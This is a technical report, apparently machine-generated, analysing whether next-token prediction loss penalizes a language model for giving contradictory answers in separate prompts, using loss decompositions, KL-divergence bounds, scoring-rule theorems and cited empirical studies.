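# Whether next-token prediction loss penalizes contradictions across separate contexts

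## How pretraining scores text and what a cross-context contradiction is

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It can answer a factual question one way in one prompt and the opposite way in another. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in separate prompts, whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and no to the second in 126 of 200. In one pair of answers, it compared hemispheres for the first question but wrote for the second that places on different continents are not meaningfully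 south of one another.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash further after pretraining, the initial stage in which a network learns to predict text, so this pair alone does not show that pretraining caused the conflict. But Arcuschin and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, a pretrained model that had not been tuned to follow instructions. It met their fairly strict criteria for systematic inconsistency on 3.25% of 4,834 such pairs of reversed questions, compared with 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a related instruction-tuned model. Later tuning is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

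Pretraining lowers a single number, the next-token loss. If that loss is higher when a model contradicts itself across prompts, more pretraining should gradually remove the contradictions. Otherwise, coherence has to come from a different kind of training or as a side effect of how networks generalize.

### The loss as a sum over contexts

Before training, developers split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position, the network takes the tokens so far, called the context, and outputs a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In training, the context usually comes from one document or from several unrelated documents packed into one window. In use, it is the prompt plus whatever the model has generated since.

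The score at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30 (the unit is the nat). The next-token loss is the average of these costs. For texts $x$ of $n$ tokens and a model $q$, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write it as

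$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right].$$

The same quantity looks different once the positions are grouped by context, as in Saunshi, Malladi and Arora's *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). Let $P(c)$ be the share of positions at which the context is $c$, and $P(y \mid c)$ the probability that token $y$ follows $c$ in the text. Then

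$$L(q) = \sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\,\bigl[-\log q(y \mid c)\bigr].$$

The pretraining loss is a sum with one term for each context, and each term depends only on the model's prediction in that context. Comparing the model's answers to two prompts would require a term that depends on both predictions, and the loss has no such term.

(Most long contexts occur only once in any corpus. $P$ is therefore best read as the process from which the text is a sample, and not as a raw count.)

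Each context's term splits further into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y P(y\mid c)\log P(y\mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y P(y\mid c)\log\frac{P(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, given the context. It depends only on the text, and no model's average loss can be lower. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Its average over contexts is the excess loss, the only part of the loss that training can reduce.

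Suppose that in some context the text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that assigns those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy. A model that assigns 50% to each has a loss of 0.693, an excess of 0.082, and one that assigns 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" has a loss of 0.765, an excess of 0.154. The last model has the highest loss even though it favors the more common answer, because log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

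As Saunshi and colleagues note, the loss is at its minimum only when the model's predictions match the text's own probabilities in every context the text contains. A model can reach this minimum whatever it predicts in contexts the text never contains.

The training signal for each token also depends on only one context. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss on a single token with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. This gradient is the predicted distribution minus a vector that has a 1 at the token that came next and 0 everywhere else.

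All of the network's predictions come from one set of weights, so an adjustment for one context shifts predictions in others, including contexts that never occur in training. Pretraining can push predictions for two prompts toward agreement only through these shared weights. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training on consistency directly, but they grant that consistent predictions may emerge at scale from objectives that score each input independently, if the process behind the data is regular enough, the model expressive enough and the data broad enough. They doubt that the data will be broad enough, since developers have nearly used up the easily available text and the inconsistencies remain. This is a judgment about how far current data will go, and it can't be settled from the formula alone.

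### Conflicting probabilities and conflicting samples

A cross-context contradiction is a set of answers or probabilities, given in separate contexts, that cannot all be right about the same world. This definition covers two different things.

One kind of contradiction is a conflict between probabilities. In the Ajay River case, exactly one of the two places is south of the other, so the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. Judging by the counts, the model gave them probabilities of about 0.01 and at most 0.37, a total of at most 0.38. More sampling would only measure this gap more precisely.

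The other kind of contradiction is between samples drawn from a single, unchanged probability. If a model gives "yes" a probability of $p$ and samples its answers at random, two answers to the same question will contradict each other with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is one half when $p$ is one half. For the reversed Ajay River question, two fresh attempts would disagree about 47% of the time if the other 74 answers were all yes.

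Pretraining computes the loss from the probability the model gave to the actual next token in the text, without sampling an answer, so two contradictory samples don't add to it. If the text in a given context is evenly split between "yes" and "no", a probability of one half for each is the best possible prediction. If the text always has "yes", a probability of one half raises the loss by 0.693 nats above the minimum, whether or not anyone samples an answer. A user can also remove the contradiction between samples without changing the loss by always taking the most probable answer.

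The blog post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* (skybrian, 2020) describes both conflicting samples and conflicting probabilities. It compares OpenAI's GPT-3 to a library, which can hold books that contradict each other without anything being wrong. If two versions of the poem "Jabberwocky" were equally common online and diverged partway through, the model would probably pick between them at random (conflicting samples). If school science and flat-earth rants came in different styles, the model would appear to hold different views of the earth's shape depending on the style it was continuing (conflicting probabilities). The post reported no test of either idea.

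Randomness is not always the main cause of inconsistent answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar asked models in separate sessions for the probabilities of logically related events in stock returns. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical across five passes, and averaging the passes improved coherence only modestly.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared models' direct probability estimates with the probabilities implied by their own answers to sub-questions, and asked a subset of the questions in three wordings. Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap of 0.26 in log-odds. For the reworded questions, Potash also computed the root mean square of the inconsistency that persists across wordings, leaving out the variation between them. It was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.28 for Gemini.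 In all seven models tested, the variation between wordings, which Potash calls rewording noise, was larger than the persistent inconsistency. Some of this variation may be a real difference between probabilities rather than sampling noise, because a reworded question is a new context.

Both studies used models that had been through further training after pretraining, and both scored probabilities that the models wrote out as numbers. The results rule out sampling as the full explanation but do not show what pretraining contributed.

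### Three verdicts on a contradiction

Comparing the model with the predictor that has the lowest possible loss on the same text shows whether the loss penalizes a contradiction.

A contradiction *raises the loss* if it comes from a prediction that departs from the text's probabilities in a context that the text contains, so that correcting the prediction would end the conflict and reduce the excess loss. Suppose that the training text answers both orderings of a question correctly every time, and a model gets only one of them right. It pays for the wrong one. The charge is for missing the text in that one context, and the calculation would be the same if the other ordering did not exist. (A case with two prompts is enough to work out the size of the charge.)

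A contradiction is *loss-neutral* if removing it would leave the loss unchanged. The simplest case is a question that never appears in the training text. Its weight $P(c)$ is zero, so no answer to it affects the loss. For example, presumably very few documents contain the question of whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, in either order. Many of the contradictions that users run into may be of this kind, and if so, whether the network contradicts itself depends entirely on how it generalizes.

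A contradiction is *loss-optimal* if the lowest-loss predictor would show it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves with a small example that this can happen. Two writers produce equal amounts of text. One always asserts a claim, the other always denies it, and their styles identify them imperfectly. Let $\rho$ measure how well style identifies the writer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The best predictor gives the claim a probability of $(1+\rho)/2$ after text in the first writer's style and $(1-\rho)/2$ after text in the second's. With $\rho = 0.6$, those are 0.8 and 0.2. Any model that gave the claim the same probability after both styles would have a higher loss, and a larger model or more text of the same kind would only bring the predictions closer to 0.8 and 0.2.

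Dragonevskiy agrees with the objection that nothing here is irrational, since style really is evidence about who is writing. The problem arises at deployment, when the style of a person's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true, and the model cannot know this. The proof holds for a corpus built to these specifications, and how much real text resembles it is an empirical question. The argument also assumes that the loss scores the two styles in separate contexts, so it would need reworking if developers placed related documents in the same context.

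### Coherence as a norm

Coherence also has two meanings. A model is coherent over strings if all its token probabilities can be derived from one probability distribution over texts. Cao and Vempala build this property into their definition of a language model. A model is coherent over propositions if its answers, read as claims about the world, obey logic and the rules of probability. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) point out that the first property does not guarantee the second, because a sentence and its negation are two strings among many, and their probabilities as strings need not add up to 1.

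Philosophers ask for coherence across propositions because beliefs are supposed to be true, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. James Joyce published the standard argument for coherence in degrees of belief, or credences, in 1998. One way to score a set of credences is to add up the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so that lower scores are better. Joyce showed that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, another set obeys them and scores better whichever claims are true.

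The Ajay River figures illustrate this if we treat 0.01 and 0.37 as credences. They score 0.397 given the real geography, and would score 1.117 if the geography were reversed. Raising both by 0.31, to 0.32 and 0.68, makes them add up to 1 and lowers the scores to 0.205 and 0.925. The change improves the score in either case, and making it requires no knowledge of geography.

Researchers disagree about whether the demand for coherence applies to language models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that it generally does not apply to models that have only been pretrained. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such a model has internal states that represent the world, but say those states exist to help predict text. If a false picture of the world predicted the text better, a model that used it would be working as intended. And since the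 text is full of contradictions, demanding coherence would go against the model's purpose. They call such models "arational" because, like toasters, the models are not subject to the demand and so cannot violate it.

In their view, training for truthfulness changes the conclusion because being true then becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, so Joyce's argument applies. They acknowledge that human raters weaken this argument by rewarding what they believe is true, which may not be what is true. In practice, a tuned model has been through both pretraining and truthfulness training, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be coherent or is accurately reproducing incoherent text.

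Other work starts from the questions a model is asked rather than the system's purpose. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), all factual questions concern one set of possible worlds, so separate prompts yield separate estimates of quantities that must be consistent with one another. This gives a clear test of coherence for any model, including one that has only been pretrained, but it does not settle whether failing the test counts as an error.

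Whether a model has contradicted itself also depends on whose beliefs its outputs express. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) lists several candidates from earlier work: the base model, a single instance of it with a particular prompt, or a persona that the model takes on. If beliefs belong to personas, a network that continues a flat-earth tract in one context and a geography textbook in another has not contradicted itself, because the two texts express different personas' beliefs. This defense seems much weaker for the Ajay River pair, whose prompts differ only in the order of the names.

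## What disagreement between two prompts costs in loss

Suppose two prompts, A and B, contain the same yes/no question in different words, such as whether goldfish can remember anything for longer than a few seconds. With only two prompts, we can write out every part of the loss that depends on the answers and calculate when a contradiction raises the loss, and by how much. We did this calculation for this report, but it relies on standard inequalities, and Saunshi and colleagues combined similar elements in a bound for text classification.

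Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the shares of all positions in the training text at which the context is A or B. The text continues with "yes" a fraction $q_A$ of the time after A and $q_B$ of the time after B. The model gives "yes" the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. (Here $q$ stands for the text and $p$ for the model, unlike in the earlier formulas.) The two prompts contribute this much to the next-token loss:

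$$w_A\bigl[-q_A\ln p_A-(1-q_A)\ln(1-p_A)\bigr]+w_B\bigl[-q_B\ln p_B-(1-q_B)\ln(1-p_B)\bigr].$$

The first bracket depends only on $p_A$ and the second only on $p_B$, so the model's best prediction after B is $q_B$, whatever it predicts after A. Making the two predictions agree does not in itself lower the loss.

Subtracting the entropy leaves the excess loss from the two prompts:

$$E = w_A\,D(q_A\|p_A)+w_B\,D(q_B\|p_B),\qquad D(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

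Here $D$ is the KL divergence for a yes/no outcome. (A real vocabulary has many other tokens. Counting all of them as "no" can only make the divergence smaller, so the lower bounds below still hold.)

### Case 1: the text gives both prompts the same answer

Suppose the text continues with "yes" 90% of the time after either prompt A or prompt B, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after A but 0.6 after B. Its expected loss is at the minimum after A, but after B it is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)=0.226$ nats above the minimum.

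The model could end the contradiction by changing its probability after B to 0.9, which would remove the excess loss, or by changing its probability after A to 0.6, which would double the excess loss if the prompts are equally common. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 after both prompts would be consistent but have a slightly higher excess loss, at 0.116 nats for each prompt and 0.233 for the pair, compared with 0.226 for the inconsistent model's pair.

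Even so, two different predictions can't both equal the same frequency, so any disagreement implies some excess loss. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum for this excess. For yes/no outcomes, it states that $D(q\|p)\ge 2(p-q)^2$ in nats. Mazumdar's *COMPSCI 650 Applied Information Theory* (2016) shows how to prove it. Both sides are zero at $p=q$. As $p$ moves away from $q$, the left side changes at the rate $(p-q)/[p(1-p)]$ and the right side at the rate $4(p-q)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast as the right.

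Writing $q$ for the shared frequency and applying the inequality to both prompts gives

$$E\;\ge\;2w_A(p_A-q)^2+2w_B(p_B-q)^2.$$

The right side is smallest when $q$ is the weighted average of the two predictions, $(w_Ap_A+w_Bp_B)/(w_A+w_B)$. Putting that value in gives a bound that holds whatever the shared frequency is:

$$E\;\ge\;\frac{2\,w_A w_B}{w_A+w_B}\,(p_A-p_B)^2.$$

For predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal weights $w$, the bound is $0.09w$, while the actual excess is $0.226w$. Part of the difference arises because the bound must hold even at the frequency of "yes" that minimizes the excess. That frequency is about 79%, where the excess would be only $0.135w$. The rest arises because Pinsker's inequality is not exact.

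The factor $w_Aw_B/(w_A+w_B)$ lies between half the smaller weight and the full smaller weight. The rarer prompt therefore sets the scale of the penalty, and making the other prompt a thousand times more common would at most double the bound.

### Case 2: the text gives the prompts different answers

Now suppose A is worded like a biology textbook and B like a thread of jokes about pets. The next word is "yes" 90% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. The predictor with the lowest possible loss assigns "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so its answers about goldfish contradict each other with no excess loss.

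If the prompts are equally common and the model must give both the same probability, the best choice is the average, 0.55. This raises the loss above its minimum by 0.293 nats at A and 0.258 at B, or 0.275 per occurrence on average. That average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two frequencies, which is the average KL divergence from each to their midpoint. By comparison, the contradiction in Case 1 raises the loss by 0.113 nats per occurrence, averaged over both prompts. In Dragonevskiy's example of two writers with recognizable styles, where the best predictions were 0.8 and 0.2, requiring the same probability for both would raise the loss by 0.193 nats.

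With unequal weights, the best single answer moves toward the more common prompt's answer. If A is nine times as common as B, it is 0.83. Using it adds 0.02 nats of loss at each occurrence of A and 0.95 at each occurrence of B, so predictions are much worse for the rarer prompt.

The argument from Case 1 extends to different frequencies. The errors at the two prompts are $p_A-q_A$ and $p_B-q_B$, and the same minimization gives

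$$E\;\ge\;\frac{2\,w_A w_B}{w_A+w_B}\,\bigl[(p_A-p_B)-(q_A-q_B)\bigr]^2.$$

The loss therefore penalizes any mismatch between the model's gap and the text's gap. If the text's gap is zero, it penalizes contradiction. Here the text's gap is 0.7, so agreement adds at least 0.245 nats to the loss per occurrence, close to the exact figure of 0.275.

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better. This doesn't show that agreement between the two prompts would lower the loss in this case, because the proof scores every credence against the same truth, while the loss scores predictions for each prompt against that prompt's own continuations. This case can arise when the training corpus contains contradictory answers to the same problem.

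Whether a contradiction is a prediction error depends on the training text, so it can't be determined from the model's answers alone. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 for "yes" have an excess loss of $0.226w$ if "yes" follows both prompts 90% of the time in the text, and zero if it follows them 90% and 60% of the time, respectively.

### Case 3: one prompt hardly ever occurs

If B never occurs in the training text, $w_B$ is zero and the model can give any $p_B$ without raising the loss. A very rare prompt has almost no effect either. Suppose that B makes up one position in a billion, that the text says "yes" 90% of the time after it, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. The loss at each occurrence is then 1.76 nats above the minimum, nearly eight times the excess in Case 1. But the average loss rises by only about $1.8\times10^{-9}$ nats, which is too small to notice on a training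 curve.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) puts the training of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at about 300 billion predictions over 143,000 steps. A prompt that accounted for one in a billion of these predictions would come up about 300 times, or once every 480 steps.

A negligible effect on the average loss does not mean that the model fails to learn the answer. By the gradient formula in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "yes" comes next, the gradient on the logit for "yes" has a size of 0.9, whether the prompt is common or rare. Rarity makes these corrections infrequent without making each of them smaller. (Within a training step, the correction is averaged with those from all the other tokens in the batch.)

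How much a few corrections change the model depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which plain gradient descent reduced the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones. Adam, the optimizer that most developers of language models use or build on, was less sensitive to frequency. This result concerns predicting rare words, and it may not fully apply to predicting common words such as "yes" after rare contexts.

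How the rest of the text changes the same weights in the meantime also matters, and a larger model seems to help. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks into the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each task instance was three tokens long, and the first two tokens determined the third. The larger models learned the rare tasks much better than the smaller ones.

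In a simplified version with regression tasks, Huang and colleagues presented the rare task in bursts separated by gaps, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small models learned some of the task at each burst and then lost it as frequent tasks overwrote the change, while large models kept enough to build on at the next burst. Spacing had a similar effect in the language models, where inserting many instances at long intervals led to a higher task loss than inserting the same number steadily.

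This gives some reason to expect larger models to get more of the rare prompts right, even when the average loss doesn't show the gain. But the rarest task in these runs was about 24 times as common as prompt B, and its instances all followed one rule, so training on one helped the model with the others. A model would get less of this help with a single oddly worded question.

Most long contexts are rarer still. Izzo notes that in the Pythia training text, strings of 20 or more tokens seldom recur except as parts of longer duplicated passages. A context that occurs once has one observed continuation, so its measured frequency of "yes" is either 0 or 1. Suppose A and B each occur once, and the process that generates the text would produce "yes" 90% of the time after either. With probability 0.18, one will be followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The predictor with the lowest loss on that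 training set would then assign probability 1 to "yes" after one prompt and to "no" after the other, so chance alone would have turned Case 1 into Case 2.

The Pythia models mostly do not fit such accidents. Izzo found that many of the contexts where their predictions differed most from the text's frequencies occurred only once or twice. In these contexts, the models spread their probability widely instead of reproducing the one continuation in the text. Their predictions there have to come from what they learned elsewhere.

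### What a low loss guarantees

The bound from Case 1 also works in reverse. When the text's frequencies are the same after both prompts, an excess loss of $E$ limits the disagreement to

$$|p_A-p_B|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{E\,(w_A+w_B)}{2\,w_Aw_B}},$$

which is $\sqrt{E/w}$ for equal weights. Take a model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats over the whole text, and two prompts that each make up a millionth of it. The limit comes out at 100. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the low loss guarantees nothing about this pair.

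A sharper inequality would not help either. If the whole excess fell on these two prompts, it would be 5,000 nats at each occurrence, while giving a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9 adds only 1.76 nats to the expected loss. The excess would have to be below $10^{-8}$ nats to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Developers can only estimate the entropy of real text, so they cannot measure the excess that precisely. At an excess of 0.01 nats, the bound would rule out even the most extreme contradiction only if each prompt made up more than 1% of the text.

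Saunshi and colleagues used Pinsker's inequality to show that a language model with low excess loss must do well on certain classification tasks, but their guarantee likewise weakens as the task's share of the text shrinks. If the task accounts for a thousandth of the contexts, a model could have a thousand times its average excess loss on those contexts and none elsewhere.

They call this the worst case and suggest that real errors may be spread more evenly. If the excess were instead 0.01 nats in every context, each prediction would be within 0.071 of the text's frequency, and two predictions with the same target would be within about 0.14 of each other, however rare the prompts.

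Izzo's measurements suggest that the errors vary widely across contexts. He compared the Pythia models' predictions with the text's frequencies by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was at most 0.0056 on 20% of a sample of contexts, but it was close to 1 on a noticeable cluster of them, even at the end of training and in the large models.

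Izzo drew the sample to cover many lengths and frequencies, so it does not represent the text as a whole, and much of the cluster consists of contexts too rare for their frequencies to be very informative. But the models' fit was also poor for some contexts that occurred more than 10,000 times, mainly those with very unpredictable continuations. The examples he lists have entropies of about 4 to 6 nats, while a yes/no question has at most 0.69. These poor fits do not show that the models misjudge contested yes/no questions, but they are evidence against assuming that a low average loss means a small error everywhere.

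A guarantee can be stronger when developers arrange for the two contexts to share a target. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, train a model to predict the same tokens twice, once from the full preceding text and once with parts of it hidden. Their objective is $L=L_{\text{full}}+\lambda L_{\text{masked}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss. It contains no comparison of the two predictions, but they prove that the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at most

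$$(\ln 2)\left[1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{L}{\min\{1,\lambda\}}\right)\right].$$

If both losses approach zero, the predictions must converge. If $\lambda$ shrinks while the first loss stays fixed, the bound rises to $\ln 2$, the largest value the divergence can take, so it no longer limits how much the predictions can differ. The same happens when a prompt is rare.

The bound uses the total loss, including entropy, so it is also weak wherever the right answer is uncertain. For example, if an answer occurs 90% of the time and the model gives it exactly 90% probability under both prompts, the loss is 0.325 on each. With $\lambda=1$, the bound then allows a divergence of up to 0.331, although the actual divergence is zero.

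### Two indirect routes to agreement

The loss has no term that compares two answers, so pretraining can make them agree only indirectly. One way is through text in which the same answers follow A and B with the same frequencies. A model that learns each set of frequencies separately will then be consistent. Training that corrects the error in Case 1 works this way, and it requires both prompts, or contexts very like them, to appear often enough to learn from. If both prompts usually precede the same false answer, the model will learn to give that false answer to both.

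The other route is through the shared weights, or parameters, by which training on A also shifts the prediction for B. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a formula for this effect under small steps of gradient descent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a formula of the same kind to the first token of a language model's answer, which is all that a yes/no question needs. With two possible answers, it reduces to

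$$\Delta p_B\;\approx\;\eta\,p_B(1-p_B)\,K(B,A)\,(y_A-p_A).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $y_A$ is 1 if the text continues A with "yes" and 0 if it continues with "no". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls $K$ the similarity term. $K$ is large and positive when the weight changes that raise the probability of "yes" after A also raise it after B, and zero when the changes that raise it after A are unrelated to those that raise it after B.

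Averaged over the text, the last factor is $q_A-p_A$, the model's error on A. The formula does not include the disagreement between A and B. In Case 1, the model already gives 0.9 after A, so further training on A has no average effect on B, even though the model still gives 0.6 after B.

Suppose a model starts by predicting 0.5 for both prompts, then trains only on A until it predicts 0.9 there. If B's similarity to A stays fixed at half of A's similarity to itself, the log-odds for B move half as far as those for A, and B ends at 0.75. More text containing A would not close the remaining gap. In practice the similarity can change during training, so longer training could bring B's prediction closer to A's or move it further away. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* notes that the similarity stays almost constant only in very wide networks with suitable starting weights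 and very small learning rates.

The network's measure of similarity between prompts need not follow logic. The two Ajay River questions have nearly the same wording but opposite right answers. If the network treats them as similar, learning "no" for one will also push the other toward "no". Shared parameters can therefore create a contradiction as well as remove one.

Some useful transfer between contexts takes place. The Pythia models were trained on windows of 2,048 tokens and predict each token from everything before it in its window, so a string at the start of a window is a different context from the same string in the middle. Izzo gave the models strings on their own, as if at the start of a window, and compared their predictions with next-token frequencies in the training text. The predictions matched frequencies from the whole corpus better than those from window starts alone.

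One reason is that the whole corpus supplies about 2,000 times as many positions to count. But the fit was also nearly the same when Izzo counted only strings that began 1 token or 1,024 tokens into a window. The models had evidently learned to treat a string much the same way wherever it appeared, although the loss does not require this. This is a mild form of transfer because the strings were identical, whereas two wordings of a question may share few words.

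Sharing weights across contexts does not force a model's answers to agree. Thrampoulidis, in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyzes a linear model that predicts the next token from a fixed vector for each context. If the vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, the model can match the text's next-token frequencies in every context as closely as desired, even when those frequencies conflict. Language models have far more contexts than dimensions and learn the vectors during training, so the result does not cover them. It does suggest that contexts influence one another partly because capacity is limited, and that a model with more capacity can more easily give contradictory answers in different contexts.

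In several of the later cases, one of the two routes is missing, so the other can be tested on its own. Contradictory corpora provide no shared correct target. If the text states a fact in only one direction, a model can learn to answer the reverse question only through shared parameters.

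## When a model's predictions must fit one probability distribution

Joyce showed that, under squared error, every incoherent set of credences scores worse than some coherent set. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended this result to every continuous proper scoring rule, including log loss. So if pretraining keeps lowering log loss, it would seem certain to make the model coherent.

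### The domination theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. The log loss is $-\ln 0.6=0.511$ nats for the event that happens and $-\ln(1-0.6)=0.916$ nats for the event that doesn't. The total is 1.427 nats whether or not it rains. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 1.386 nats in either case, which is 0.041 nats lower.

In general, a forecaster gives probabilities $f_1,\dots,f_n$ to $n$ events, a single outcome determines which events are true, and the total score is the sum of the scores for each event, where lower is better. The forecasts are coherent if some probability distribution over the outcomes yields them. If they are not coherent, some coherent set $g_1,\dots,g_n$ has a lower total for every possible outcome. If they are coherent, every other set has a higher total for at least one outcome.

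The proof is geometric. Write each outcome $v$ as a list of ones and zeros for the true and false events, so that rain is (1, 0) and no rain is (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these lists, which in this example are the pairs that add up to 1. Under log loss, the cost of a forecast $f$ when $v$ happens is $\sum_i D(v_i\|f_i)$, where $D$ is again the KL divergence for a yes/no outcome. Let $g$ be the coherent forecast for which $\sum_i D(g_i\|f_i)$ is smallest. Then for every outcome,

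$$\sum_i D(v_i\|g_i)\;\le\;\sum_i D(v_i\|f_i)-\sum_i D(g_i\|f_i).$$

Switching from $f$ to $g$ therefore saves at least the divergence between them. In the rain example, $g$ is (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence is $2D(0.5\|0.6)=0.041$, which is the whole saving. (Log loss can be infinite for forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, and Predd and colleagues treat those separately.)

The theorem shows only that *some* coherent forecast does better. Probabilities of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain are coherent, but their loss is 4.605 nats if it rains.

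### What the theorem needs

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. Predd and colleagues note that each event can have its own proper scoring rule, so some events can count for more than others. If the forecast of rain counts double, changing forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to about 0.53 and 0.47 lowers the total loss by 0.054 nats whether or not it rains. Pruss's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reports later proofs that don't require the total to be a sum of separate scores, and it replaces continuity with a weaker condition. Dragonevskiy shows that, under squared error, correcting violations of only some of the rules of coherence also improves a forecaster's score in every case.

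The guarantee is weaker when an event has no weight in the score. If only the forecast of rain counts, changing the other probability from 0.6 to 0.4 restores coherence but doesn't change the score. Similarly, a prompt that never occurs in the training text has no weight in the training loss.

Pretraining generally does not meet the condition that one outcome must settle all the events. A corpus can contain both "it rained on Tuesday" and "it did not rain on Tuesday" about the same town, so the events being scored are which words appear in each text, not whether it rained.

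Suppose that some documents contain the question "Did it rain on Tuesday?" and others contain "Was Tuesday dry?", and that "yes" follows each question 60% of the time because the writers disagree. The weather has two possible outcomes, but the next words in a pair of these documents have four: yes to both, no to both, and the two mixed cases. Any pair of probabilities for "yes" is a weighted average of those four, so 0.6 and 0.6 is a coherent forecast of the texts. By the second half of the theorem, no other forecast does at least as well in all four cases. When both answers are "yes", for example, the total loss is 1.022 nats for 0.6 and 0.6 and 1.386 for 0.5 and 0.5. Averaged over the corpus, 0.6 and 0.6 has the lowest possible loss, and switching to 0.5 and 0.5 would add 0.020 nats at each question.

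Within a single context, the theorem's condition does hold, because the next token determines whether each of the statements "the next token is yes" and "the next token is no" is true. But the loss has no incoherence to penalize there, because the network's last step, softmax, already makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

An evaluator can meet the missing condition by scoring a model's forecasts against real events. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, a day's stock returns settle all the linked events, so the theorem applies to each model's forecasts. Across 15 models, the average profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a factor of 100. The models' average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate (the rank correlation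 was 0.91), but a very large difference in coherence went with a small difference in error. Even a loss that scored forecasts against real events might therefore push a model only weakly toward coherence.

### Masked models and the counting argument

Whether a model's predictions about texts fit a single distribution over texts depends on which predictions the model makes. A masked model, such as Google's BERT or T5, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides of them. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) shows by a counting argument that such a model can contradict itself in a way that a left-to-right model cannot.

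If the first word of a two-word text is "brown" or "white" and the second is "cats" or "dogs", there are four possible texts. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so a joint distribution has three free probabilities. A left-to-right model also has three: the probability of "brown", the probability of "cats" after "brown", and the probability of "cats" after "white". A masked model that predicts one hidden word at a time has four, because it predicts the second word given either first word and the first word given either second word.

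Any three of the masked model's probabilities determine what the fourth should be, provided none of them is 0 or 1. Suppose the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.8 after "brown" and 0.5 after "white", and gives "brown" a probability of 0.5 before "cats". The only joint distribution that fits these numbers gives "brown" a probability of 0.2 before "dogs". But the model computes that fourth prediction from a different input, so it could be 0.5 instead. Color and animal would then be linked when the model predicts the second word but independent when it predicts the first.

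For texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|V|$, the counts are

$$\underbrace{|V|^L-1}_{\text{joint distribution}}\qquad\underbrace{|V|^L-1}_{\text{left to right}}\qquad\underbrace{L\left(|V|^L-|V|^{L-1}\right)}_{\text{one masked token}}$$

With a large vocabulary, the masked model has about $L$ times as many free probabilities as a joint distribution. Predictions with several tokens hidden add more.

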